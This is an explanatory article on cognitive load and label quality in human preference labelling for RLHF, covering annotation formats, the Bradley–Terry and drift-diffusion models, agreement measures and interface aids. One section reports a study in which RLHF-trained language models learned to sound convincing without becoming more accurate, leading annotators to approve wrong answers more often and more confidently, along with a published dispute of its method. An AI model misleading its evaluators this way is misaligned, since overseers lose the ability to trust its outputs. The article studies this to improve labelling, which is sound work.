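# Cognitive load in human preference labelling, and when more complex annotation formats reduce label quality

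## Label formats, cognitive load and label quality

In human preference labelling, people called annotators judge an AI system's outputs, called responses, so that developers can train the system to produce more of what people judge to be good. The main use of preference labelling is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of fine-tuning language models, the systems behind chatbots.

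Developers buy these judgements because nobody has written a formula for a helpful or well-phrased answer, but people can usually recognise such an answer. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the core intuition that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing the good one. In Lambert's example, a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, and the buyer expects to throw out much of the early batches.

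*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at OpenAI used such labels to train InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them. Annotators then ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team fitted a reward model to these rankings, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They then trained the language model to produce responses with high reward-model scores. Annotators preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The rankings affect the language model only through the reward model, so a systematic mistake in the labels becomes part of what the language model is trained to produce.

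Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives every response a hidden quality score r and turns the difference between two scores into the chance that an annotator prefers one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the chance that an annotator picks A is about 73%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same result because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising a penalty equal to −log P of the choice the annotator made. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, and choosing B pushes the scores almost three times as hard. If the reward model already ranks a pair correctly, an accidental click on the wrong response therefore harms the scores more than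 a correct label improves them. In *Lecture 2* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert treats the formula as a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

### One prompt in seven formats

An annotation format is the question put to the annotator together with the form of the answer. Suppose the prompt is "Why is Spain hotter in July than in January?" and a model has produced four responses:

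- A: "The Earth's axis is tilted. In July the northern half leans towards the Sun, so sunlight falls more steeply and the days are longer."
- B: "Because of the tilt of the Earth's axis."
- C: "The Earth's orbit is an ellipse. In July the planet passes closest to the Sun and receives the most heat, while in January it is at its farthest."
- D: "Because July is a summer month."

A and B are correct. C is fluent and wrong (the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January), and D explains nothing.

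| Format | What the annotator reads | What the annotator holds in mind | Example answer | Resulting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Two responses | Both responses | A is better than B | One ordered pair |
| Rating | One response | The response and a sense of what each point on the scale means | A gets 5 out of 5 | One number per response |
| Best-worst set | Four responses | The best and worst candidates so far | A best, D worst | Five ordered pairs |
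| Full ranking | Four responses | The whole provisional order | A, B, C, D | Six ordered pairs |
| Strength label | Two responses | Both responses and the meaning of "slightly" and "much" | A is much better than D | One ordered pair with a grade |
| Probability label | One or two responses | The reasons for and against, weighed into a number | 30% likely that C is right | A number between 0 and 1 |
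| Rubric | One response and a list of criteria | The response and the current criterion | A gets 2, 2 and 1 on three criteria | Several sub-scores and a total |

Pairwise comparison is popular partly because its results can be used directly in the Bradley–Terry formula. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) judge comparisons generally easier to provide than ratings, but add that each one conveys relatively little information. An annotator would need six comparisons to cover every pair among four responses, and would see each response three times.

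Rating requires reading only one text at a time, but the annotator still has to judge it against others that are not on the screen. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, list several problems with rating scales: two annotators may give the same item a 7 and an 8, one annotator's scores may drift over time, some people favour the middle of the scale, and a scale can have too few or too many points. Developers can turn ratings into ordered pairs by subtracting one score from another, but not when two texts have the same score.

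In a best-worst set, two choices imply several pairwise comparisons. If A is best of four responses, it beats B, C and D, and if D is worst, B and C also beat D. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) lists the same five pairs out of the six that four items can form. With n responses, the two choices settle 2n − 3 pairs. Here they leave B and C unranked. In the Spain example, these are the terse correct answer and the fluent wrong one, probably the comparison a developer would most like to have. A single misjudgement can also affect several pairs. If an annotator mistakenly names C best, with D still worst, the set records C above both A and B, which makes two of the five pairs wrong. To score each item, Kiritchenko and Mohammad subtracted the percentage of times annotators picked it as worst from the percentage of times they picked it as best.

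A full ranking also orders the middle pair. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine responses at a time, and nine responses yield 36 pairs. These pairs are not independent evidence, because they all come from one person reading one prompt and each response appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled such pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass, so they had to process all the pairs from a prompt together.

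In a pairwise comparison, strength labels also record how strongly the annotator prefers one response. Some scales have five points with a tie in the middle, and Anthropic's early work used eight points and no tie. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce these labels to a plain win or loss before training, in which case the annotator's extra effort has no effect on the reward model. Meta did use preference strength in training Llama 2, subtracting a margin from the score difference so that strong preferences produced wider gaps. It dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the gains had diminished.

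A probability label can be about truth (how likely C is to be right) or preference (how likely another annotator is to prefer A to B). The preference version fits the Bradley–Terry model because a probability of 90% corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. But the annotator must tell 90% from 80%, which few people have practice doing.

A rubric moves much of the judgement from the annotator to the person who wrote the rubric. Suppose it has three criteria: correct cause (0 to 2), explanation of the mechanism (0 to 2) and plain wording (0 or 1). A scores 5 and D scores 1. B gets 2, 0 and 1, while C gets 0, 2 and 1, so B, which is correct, ties at 3 with C, which is wrong. Each sub-score is defensible, but the total can't be used to choose between B and C unless the designer gives correctness more weight.

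### Cognitive load and satisficing

Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on attention and working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. The concept comes from research on teaching. *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* distinguishes two sources of load, which add up. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself and grows with the number of elements a person must consider together. An annotator who knows that the Earth is closest to the Sun in January can reject response C at once, but one who doesn't must combine the shape of the orbit, the time of year and the hemisphere. Extraneous load comes from the way the task presents the material, such as a scale with vague points or a response that runs off the screen. (Older accounts include a third kind, germane load, which many researchers now treat as part of intrinsic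 load.) According to *Can students benefit from prompting during experimentation?*, design can change extraneous load but has little effect on intrinsic load, and performance suffers once the total exceeds what working memory can hold.

Cognitive load theory fits annotation imperfectly. Extraneous load serves no purpose in a lesson, but in labelling, part of the load that a format adds is needed to get the extra data. An annotator who keeps four responses in mind can settle five pairs with two answers, by picking the best and the worst. Kaufmann and colleagues state as a general rule that rankings can provide more information than pairs and put a higher cognitive burden on the annotator. The rule is plausible, but it is not obvious whether best-worst sets or ratings are more demanding, since every rating involves hidden comparisons. Kiritchenko and Mohammad raised the question but left its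 measurement outside the scope of their experiment.

Researchers who do measure load most often ask people about it. The NASA Task Load Index questionnaire has six questions, on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, success, effort and frustration. *Bringing usability testing to the front lines*, a study of infusion pumps with critical care nurses, used a scale from 0 to 100 for each. The original index weights the six answers, but the "raw" version, a plain average, has become much more common. An annotator who answers 70, 5, 40, 30, 60 and 35 has a raw index of 40. This average slightly understates the load of a reading task because physical demand is near zero, so a designer comparing two formats does better to look at mental demand and effort separately.

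Time per answer is easy to record but ambiguous, because a three-second answer can mean an easy pair or an annotator who did not read. Gaze tracking helps distinguish these cases by recording which passages the annotator looked at and how often they returned to them. Mouse tracking is a cheaper substitute that records scrolling, hovering and hesitation before a click. Neither method measures cognitive load directly, since a person may reread a sentence because it is difficult or because it is interesting.

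Overloaded annotators tend to satisfice, giving an answer that will pass instead of working out the best one. On the Spain example, they might pick the longest response, pick the one on the left, or give everything a 4. Satisficing leaves no missing labels in the data. To detect it, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend randomising the order of presentation, because an annotator who always picks the left-hand response will then show a preference for position regardless of content. They also describe a related problem that diligence can't fix. Drawing on the survey researcher Jon Krosnick, they point out that people without any real opinion still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

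### What counts as label quality

"Label quality" can refer to several quantities, and they come apart.

Accuracy is the share of labels that match a known answer, so measuring it requires items whose answers have already been established. In their rating task, Kiritchenko and Mohammad labelled 5% of the items themselves and discarded all the work of any annotator whose accuracy on those items was below 70%.

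Agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Among the annotators who produced the InstructGPT training data, it was 72.6%, which is modest given that random choices on pairwise comparisons would agree 50% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and all annotators alike, each annotator would have sided with the majority about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), and no reward model could predict their individual labels more accurately than that.

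Split-half reliability measures the consistency of scores built from many labels. Researchers randomly split each item's labels into two halves, compute scores from each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged the correlation over 100 random splits. Repeatability measures how consistently one person labels the same item twice. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad showed annotators 180 words and phrases a second time, minutes to days later, 37% of the repeated ratings differed from the first, by 1.27 points on average on a nine-point scale. Such inconsistency can change conclusions. In the data Ghafouri and colleagues examined, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

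The remaining measure is the accuracy of the resulting reward model, meaning how often it predicts which response an annotator preferred. For the InstructGPT reward models, accuracy was 72.4% for annotators whose labels were used in training and 69.6% for others. Of the measures, this is the closest to what a developer is paying for, yet Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls it a proxy for a proxy, because the real goal is a better language model. It can also fail to reveal bad labels. In the experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not detect swapped preferences, and the resulting instability carried over into the reward models without visibly changing standard evaluation metrics.

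Only accuracy compares the labels with anything outside the annotators' own judgements. Suppose ten annotators compare B, the terse correct answer, with C, the fluent wrong one, and nine choose C because it seems to explain more. Of the 45 possible pairs of annotators, 36 agree, so agreement is 80%, higher than among the InstructGPT annotators, but accuracy is 10%. The nine would probably choose C again next week, and a reward model trained on their labels would predict those labels well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data, with fact-checking and expert labels as remedies. Conversely, annotators may split evenly between a brief and a detailed answer, both correct, because their tastes differ, in which case low agreement is not a sign of error.

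A best-worst set yields five ordered pairs where a pairwise comparison yields one, but the five pairs overlap and take longer to produce, and a tired annotator gets more of them wrong. The more demanding format is therefore better only if it yields more usable information per hour of annotator time.

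## How the difficulty of a judgement affects accuracy and speed

The amount of usable information annotators produce in an hour depends on the material as well as the format. Using the same pairwise comparison format, they may judge one pair correctly in five seconds and get the next one wrong after two minutes.

A pair of responses can be hard to compare for several reasons. The responses may be close in quality. They may be long, so that reading takes most of the time and some annotators don't finish. Each may have merits the other lacks, as when one is curt but correct and the other is friendly but has a small mistake, and the annotator must decide how much the mistake matters. Or the choice may depend on a fact the annotator can't check. Among the answers about Spain, almost anyone can tell that A (the tilt of the axis, with the mechanism) is better than D ("July is a summer month").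 Choosing between B (the tilt, in one line) and C (the false story about the Earth's orbit) is hard only for people who don't know the astronomy, and many of them won't notice that it is hard.

### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model to describe how people choose between two options. It predicts both how likely a person is to choose correctly and how long the choice takes.

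Picture the annotator keeping a running balance of evidence that starts at zero. Evidence for the better response moves the balance up, and evidence for the worse one moves it down. On average the balance climbs at a steady rate m, the drift, which stands for the quality difference between the responses. Random noise also jolts it up and down. There are two barriers, one at +a and one at −a, and the annotator decides as soon as the balance touches either of them. Touching the upper barrier means a correct choice and touching the lower one a mistake. The distance a therefore measures caution, meaning how much evidence this person wants before answering. With noise of unit strength, the two results are:

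P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2am))

mean decision time = (a/m) × tanh(am)

Here the function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. If the responses are equally good (m = 0), the labeller is equally likely to choose either one and takes an average time of a². Time is in arbitrary units.

| Quality difference m | Caution a | Chance of a correct choice | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
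| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 60% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 69% | 3.80 |

At a = 1, the close pair (m = 0.2) takes 30% longer to judge than the clear one (m = 1), and its label is only 60% accurate, not much better than a guess. Doubling the caution to a = 2 raises accuracy on the clear pair from 88% to 98%, but the decision takes two and a half times as long. On the close pair, it raises accuracy only to 69%, and the decision takes nearly four times as long.

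The extra deciding time matters less once reading time is included. Suppose one unit of time is ten seconds and reading takes a minute. Doubling the caution on the close pair then lengthens the whole job from about 70 seconds to 98. Collecting two more hasty labels instead would bring the total to about 210 seconds, because each new annotator has to read everything again, and the majority label would be only 65% accurate. So if mistakes are pure noise, one careful annotator is a better choice than three hurried ones. The formulas don't capture differences in annotators' knowledge and taste, which are a reason to use several.

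Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* that the formula for the choice is the Bradley–Terry model with a score difference of 2am. A hurried annotator (a = 0.5) facing a clear pair (m = 1) chooses correctly 73% of the time, and so does a more careful annotator (a = 1) facing a pair half as far apart (m = 0.5). A reward model trained only on the choices can't distinguish these cases, so haste makes all responses look closer in quality than they are. However, the decision times differ by a factor of four (0.23 against 0.92).

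Li and colleagues use this to learn from response times as well as choices. If each choice counts as +1 or −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals m/a. Adding response times helps most when preferences are strong. At a = 1, annotators pick the better response 98.2% of the time when m = 2 and 99.8% when m = 3. It would take a great many labels to tell these rates apart, but the mean time falls by almost a third, from 0.48 to 0.33. In simulations built on three real datasets, Li and colleagues made fewer errors in identifying the best option when they added response times, though the times helped little for weak preferences.

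Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the method to neural-network reward models. They also proved that, for linear reward functions, the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when the method uses only choices, but polynomially when it also uses response times. But their test on realistic material used images, and there is a reason to doubt that the result carries over to text.

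### Reading time and length

In the drift-diffusion model, decision time starts once the annotator has taken in both options. Li and colleagues treat the time before that as constant for each person. This is a reasonable simplification for pictures, but Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks that time may depend on the text. Reading two long responses could easily take up most of the total time.

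In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), contractors compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, taking three to five seconds per answer. With very short clips, they spent most of their effort understanding what was happening. With longer clips, evaluation time grew roughly in proportion to length. Comparing longer clips was more helpful than comparing shorter ones, but less helpful per frame. The team therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which evaluation time was roughly proportional to length.

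In the Atari games, contractors often found longer clips easier to compare because they gave more context. With human labels, the system never got past the first level of Qbert, and Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be because the short clips were confusing.

*SP3O* (2026), a method for training directly on such comparisons, includes a theoretical analysis of the same trade-off. If annotators can view N time steps in total and each clip has L steps, they can judge N/(2L) pairs, so 10,000 steps allow 1,000 pairs of five-step clips or 100 pairs of fifty-step clips. According to this analysis, very short clips leave an error that more data won't remove, because the annotator has to guess what would happen after the last step, while long clips leave too few pairs, which makes the estimates noisy. The best length is therefore somewhere in between. The calculation counts only the steps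 viewed and leaves out the fixed effort of working out what is going on in each clip, which would make the best length longer.

Text differs from video in that an annotator can stop reading at any point. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded what annotators read. They had 300 people judge 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses from a public dataset on helpfulness, with three people judging each pair. The interface blurred the text, and annotators uncovered it by moving the mouse along the words. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, contains each annotator's choice and the words they uncovered, for how long and in what order.

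The average item had an 84-word prompt and two responses of about 136 words each. Annotators spent well over 300 milliseconds per word on the responses, so reading both in full would take about a minute and a half. Many didn't read everything. They rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response but skipped more towards the end, and they skipped more of the response they went on to reject. Some of this skipping is sensible, since a response that opens with nonsense is unlikely to improve. But an error in the last sentence of a long response is less likely to affect the label than the same error in the first.

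Annotators re-read text in 54% of trials, most often the response they ended up choosing. Those who re-read were more likely to agree with each other. Those who went back and forth between the two responses were more likely to disagree, which fits the drift-diffusion model's account of evidence that wavers for a long time before reaching a decision threshold. Annotators who disagreed were also slower, taking 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed. The model predicts slower decisions for close pairs, but the difference is only 7%, far too small to sort individual items by. Annotators read almost the same share of words whether they agreed (58%) or disagreed (57%).

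These findings have limits. The mouse interface slows people down, as several pilot participants complained. De Langis and colleagues also left out the longest tenth of the items, where skipping is probably worse.

### Close pairs and trade-offs

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), an OpenAI study on summarising Reddit posts, reports how often annotators preferred the same summary as the researchers did. The rate ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. A hard comparison was between two random samples from the same trained model, while an easy one was between a sample from a weaker model and a summary written by a person.

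That range reflects both the annotators' skill and the difficulty of the pairs. The researchers' own agreement rates come closer to isolating difficulty. They agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. If all pairs within each group were equally hard, each researcher would have sided with the majority view about 77% of the time on the hard pairs and 89% on the easy ones. The researchers had designed the task, so unclear instructions are unlikely to explain the gap.

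Agreement among the researchers rose to about 95% in cases they had discussed. Much of the disagreement may have come from one person spotting something another had missed, which more care could fix. But discussion also makes people converge for social reasons, and Stiennon and colleagues don't describe how they picked the cases to discuss.

More labels per pair also helped. Taking the most common label from three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the researchers' labels had always been correct, a majority vote of three independent annotators would have matched them 81% of the time, but the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues still collected just one label for most comparisons so that they could cover more of them.

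In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a team from Cambridge, Stanford and other universities studied whether people want a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants compared two responses to their own earlier ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their personal details and one without. To separate noise from differences in taste, the team had ten participants judge 75 pairs again three days later without seeing their previous answers.

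They preferred the same response in 51 of the 75 cases (68.0%). They chose it again in 17 of the 29 cases (58.6%) where they had first called it "slightly better", and in 34 of the 46 (73.9%) where they had called it "much better". Stated strength seems to track how firm a preference is, as the drift-diffusion model predicts, but with so few cases the 15-point gap (about 1.4 standard errors) could easily be due to chance. People also failed to repeat about a quarter of their "much better" judgements, which may be more striking than the gap. The team concluded that the "slightly better" labels were too inconsistent and used only the stronger ones for its reward model.

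The team had used a language model to select these pairs for substantial differences between the responses. Participants probably had to decide whether a personal touch made up for a presumptuous or narrower answer, and that kind of trade-off can be difficult even when the differences are obvious.

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, tested that idea directly, though with phone plans, lotteries and delayed payments instead of text. They claim that difficulty depends on the difference in value between the options divided by their dissimilarity. In one example, plan Y costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte, plan X costs $11 plus $3.45 per gigabyte, and plan X′ costs $32 plus $1.60 per gigabyte. For a customer who uses 11.4 gigabytes a month, X and X′ both save about $11 compared with Y. X has practically the same monthly fee as Y and cheaper data, so there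 is practically no trade-off. X′ is $21 worse on the fee and $32 better on data. The saving is about 99% of the combined fee and data differences for X, and about 21% for X′.

In the phone-plan experiment, participants chose plans for a fictional customer and earned more if they picked the cheaper one, so every choice had a correct answer. Shubatt and Yang used 662 choice problems, with an average of 37 choices for each, and repeated some problems to test consistency. When a problem was repeated, people chose a different plan about 5% of the time if one plan was better on nearly everything, and more than four times as often if the trade-offs were greatest. Errors, self-reported uncertainty and response times also rose with the trade-offs. All of these relationships held when Shubatt and Yang controlled for the value difference, so close prices alone don't explain them. Inconsistency rose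 in the same way for the delayed payments, and from 16% to nearly 30% for the lotteries.

This result is better controlled than any on preference labels, because the correct answer and the size of each trade-off are known. But phone plans are very different from chatbot responses. A plan lists its attributes as numbers, whereas an annotator has to find the merits of a response in the text and isn't told how much each is worth. That seems likely to make trade-offs harder, but nobody in these studies measured it. The result also means that m in the drift-diffusion model can't depend only on the difference in quality. For the same difference in overall quality, m will be lower if the two responses have different strengths.

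### Facts that annotators cannot check

More time and care make the label worse when the evidence points the wrong way, unlike in the cases so far. If C's story about the Earth's orbit sounds more convincing than B's single line, the balance drifts towards the wrong barrier. With m = −1, the annotator is right 12% of the time at a = 1 but only 2% at a = 2, because a careful person who can't look anything up is exposed to the misleading argument for longer.

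*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often annotators make such mistakes under a time limit. In the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw a question about a passage, two possible answers, and a language model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which most adults need a quarter of an hour to read. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Annotators in both tasks earned more money for correct judgements.

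Before Wen and colleagues trained the model with RLHF, annotators misjudged about 41% to 43% of its answers in the reading task, where guessing would give 50%, and 31.3% in the programming task. After training, its answers were hardly more accurate, but annotators' error rate in the reading task rose to 48.2% with one reward model and 58.5% with another, and in the programming task to 45.7%. The 58.5% rate is worse than guessing, as a negative drift would produce. Annotators also became more confident in their wrong approvals, so asking them how sure they were would not have exposed the problem.

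In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how Wen and colleagues trained the model. They found that the code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. A model trained like this has little chance to learn to answer correctly, so it learns to sound convincing instead. After Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and switched to a newer language model, training raised its accuracy in the reading task from 49% to 72%. They did this for only one of the three training set-ups and did not repeat the experiment with human annotators.

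The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it has much less effect on the finding that matters for an annotation project. Skilled and motivated annotators who had the passage but no time to read it did little better than chance even before the disputed training, and worse than chance when the arguments became more persuasive. It is unclear how much of this was due to the time limit, because Wen and colleagues had no group that judged the same answers without one. The correct answers came from three to five readers without a time limit, so the questions were at least answerable for people who read the passage.

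### Sorting material before choosing a format

A designer who knows the main source of difficulty in the material can choose a format to suit it. When responses are long, each extra response on the screen adds a lot of reading. In a full ranking, comparisons between responses of similar quality take up most of the time and provide the least information. When annotators can't check the facts in a response, no format helps unless someone supplies those facts.

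Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018), in *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, propose a score for sorting items that adds three numbers between 0 and 1: annotators' agreement on the item, an automatic predictor's certainty about its label, and annotators' labelling speed. Speed is the median labelling time, rescaled so that the fastest item gets 1 and the slowest gets 0. A tweet with an agreement of 0.92, a predictor certainty of 0.68 and a speed of 0.80 scores 2.40 out of 3. A clustering algorithm then splits the items into easy and difficult ones.

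Räbiger and colleagues studied 500 tweets about a US presidential debate, which 44 students had labelled for relevance and sentiment. Predictors trained on the easy tweets performed up to 6% better, provided the annotators had already had some practice. They suggest that projects could save money by not labelling difficult items.

Leaving difficult items out of preference data would be premature. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels helped the reward model less than confident ones, but that removing them made it worse. The tweet predictor may explain part of the contradiction between this result and the tweet study, because it copied the labels of the most similar tweets, so a single wrong label directly harmed its predictions. A reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons can average out more of the noise. Developers also need close pairs once a model has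 become good and most of its responses are similar. It makes more sense to use difficulty to decide which items get more time or a second annotator.

To adapt the score to preference labels, a designer could have three annotators judge a few hundred pairs, then compute the same three quantities with an existing reward model as the predictor. It would be better to compare the time spent on each pair with the time spent on others of similar length, because raw time would make all long pairs count as difficult. The adapted score would still rate a pair as easy if most annotators quickly chose a fluent wrong response, as they might with B and C. The only way to catch such pairs is to have someone with the relevant knowledge, or the time to look things up, review a sample and mark those whose verdict depends on a fact.

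Speed is also a misleading guide to the quality of an individual answer. Suppose an annotator spends eight seconds on a pair of responses totalling 270 words, which is enough time to read about 30 words at an ordinary speed. That may be enough if one response opens by refusing a harmless request, but if both open well, the annotator has in effect not read them. The time is the same in both cases. The share of words uncovered in a mouse-tracking interface may also be the same, and de Langis and colleagues say that this measure, too, can mean either carelessness or a clear-cut choice.

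Other people's answers to the same pairs help to distinguish fast answers given after reading from those given without reading. Suppose annotators who evidently read both responses match the majority on these pairs 90% of the time, while one annotator's fast answers match it 74% of the time. Random clicking would match it 50% of the time, so a mixture of 60% read and 40% unread pairs would give 74% (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50). The 40% estimate is too low if the annotator clicks on the longer response without reading, because the majority often prefers the longer response too. An annotator with that habit will disagree with the majority on pairs in which the shorter response is clearly better.

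## Making the material easier to judge

A designer can change how annotators see the material before changing the question. Much of the work in comparing two long responses is finding a point in one and remembering it while looking for its counterpart in the other. A better display can reduce some of this extraneous load, though it can't supply facts the annotator doesn't know.

### Splitting responses into claims

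*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that does much of the searching for the annotator. GPT-4 breaks every sentence into claims that each carry one piece of information, keeping the original words as far as possible. For example, it splits a sentence about an actor who has also written and directed two short films and is developing his first feature into four claims, one each for the acting, the writing, the directing and the feature. Another model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the conversation, and the interface prints the less relevant ones in paler grey. A line with a keyword joins claims from the two responses that are similar in meaning. The original texts stay on the screen, and annotators can choose whether to open the list of claims with a button.

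For responses A and C about Spain, the interface would probably link the claim that the northern half of the Earth leans towards the Sun in July to the claim that the Earth is closest to the Sun in July. The annotator would see at once that the explanations differ, but would still need to know which is true.

Shi and colleagues tested the interface on 160 people from the crowdwork site Prolific. Each person judged five pairs in a plain side-by-side display and five in DxHF. Their choices matched the reference label 61.6% of the time with the plain display and 66.3% with DxHF, a gain of 4.7 percentage points (p = 0.03). DxHF took 18 seconds longer per pair on average. Excluding participants who had given the highest certainty rating left 138 people and raised the gain to 6.4 points (p = 0.006).

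Eighteen seconds is little extra time for that gain. If mistakes were independent and equally likely on every pair, a majority vote of three annotators using the plain display would be right 67.1% of the time, barely more often than one annotator using DxHF. The two additional annotators would need much more than 18 seconds just to read the material.

The gain is less certain. The study used only ten pairs, which Shi and colleagues chose to suit the task, excluding pairs that had very short responses, differed greatly in length or required specialist knowledge. They measured accuracy as agreement with the people who originally annotated the dataset for Anthropic. The larger gain among uncertain participants is also hard to interpret. Participants rated their certainty after using each interface, and some said that DxHF had made them more confident, so the uncertain answers from the two interfaces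 may not be comparable.

It is also unclear which part of the interface helps. In a follow-up study, 36 people used the full version, a version without links and a version without relevance shading. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full version, 65.7% without links and about 63% without shading. Each version received 108 answers, so the full version had one more correct answer than the version without links and about four more than the version without shading. Participants rated the full version as the most useful. Neither study tested the list of claims with both links and shading removed.

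For the bare list, the evidence comes from simulated annotators. A language model scored 50 pairs for helpfulness, either as whole texts or claim by claim, and a version of the Bradley–Terry formula with adjustable noise turned the scores into choices. The claim-by-claim method did better when the simulated annotators were very noisy. However, Shi and colleagues describe the claim-based score as an average, while their formula adds up the claims' scores. Suppose two responses have ten claims each, and score 0.6 and 0.5 both as whole texts and on every claim. The sums are then 6 and 5. At a noise setting of β = 1, the simulated annotator picks the better response 52% of the time from the whole-text scores and 73% of the time from the sums, although its judgement is no better. If the simulation used sums, part of the claim-by-claim method's advantage is an artefact of adding up the scores.

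Splitting a text into claims can also hide faults that are visible only when the text is read as a whole. If two responses make identical claims but one is badly organised, their lists of claims will look equally good. A patronising tone may disappear once GPT-4 reduces the text to short statements. Shi and colleagues say that the interface isn't well suited to judging coherence, tone or style, and one participant warned about no longer reading the text as a whole. The relevance shading creates another problem, because irrelevance can be a fault. If a response answers the question and then rambles for three paragraphs, the interface fades the rambling, and the annotator may not penalise it.

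### Letting annotators do the highlighting

A simpler aid lets the annotator decide what to look for. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) describes work with six trained annotators at Google who had spent six months using a plain interface to pick the best of five summaries of an article. The researchers asked them what was wrong with it, then built a new interface with more readable text and a highlighting tool. When annotators selected a word, the tool marked every occurrence of it in the article and the summaries, so they could check more quickly whether a summary covered a particular person or event.

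The annotators judged 500 articles with each interface, with three annotators per article. With the new interface, they took longer and agreed with each other less. The team measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average kappa over all pairs of annotators was 0.59 with the old interface and 0.46 with the new one. Assuming all five summaries were equally likely to be chosen, two annotators picked the same one about 67% of the time with the old interface and 57% with the new one.

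The drop in agreement can't be attributed to the highlighting, because the team also changed the question. The new interface asked annotators to choose as many top summaries as they liked and rank them, which Gooding and colleagues consider more demanding. The annotators were also new to the interface. Kappa over the last 100 annotations was 0.52, so lack of practice may explain almost half of the drop. To test whether a new display works, a designer has to keep the question the same.

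The highlighting tool may have had little effect either way, since the annotators rarely used it. They selected 1,836 words over about 1,500 judgements, little more than one word per judgement, and one annotator selected none. Yet all six said in written feedback that the tool was useful. Gooding and colleagues suspect that people may praise a tool to please their employer, which is also a reason to be careful with the praise for DxHF.

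The two most frequent highlighters looked for different things. On the 71 articles where both used the tool, the words they both highlighted made up 56% of one annotator's selection and only 22% of the other's. DxHF gives every annotator the same emphasis, which probably makes them agree more, whether or not the emphasis is right. If the relevance model gives a high score to C's false claim about the Earth's orbit, which does address the question, every annotator will look there first. Their mistakes are then no longer independent, and a majority vote won't remove them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the language model could introduce its own bias, so they keep the full text available.

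### Shortening the list of options

Annotators also have to read the list of possible answers. In *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024) studied how the list's length affects people who label emotions in Reddit comments. The task isn't preference labelling, but the study measured cognitive load directly, which the two interface studies did not.

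Three groups of 29 people labelled the same comments and could choose several emotions for each. One group had a fixed list of 11 emotions and another a fixed list of 30. For the third group, GPT-4 shortened the list of 30 for each comment by removing the emotions it classified as definitely absent. This removed more than 70% of the options, leaving fewer than nine on average.

| | 11 emotions | 30 emotions | Filtered by GPT-4 |
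|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on which annotators felt restricted | 33.5% | 11.6% | 13.9% |
| Seconds per comment | 18.0 | 25.0 | 17.4 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 6.17 | 6.31 |
| Agreement (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

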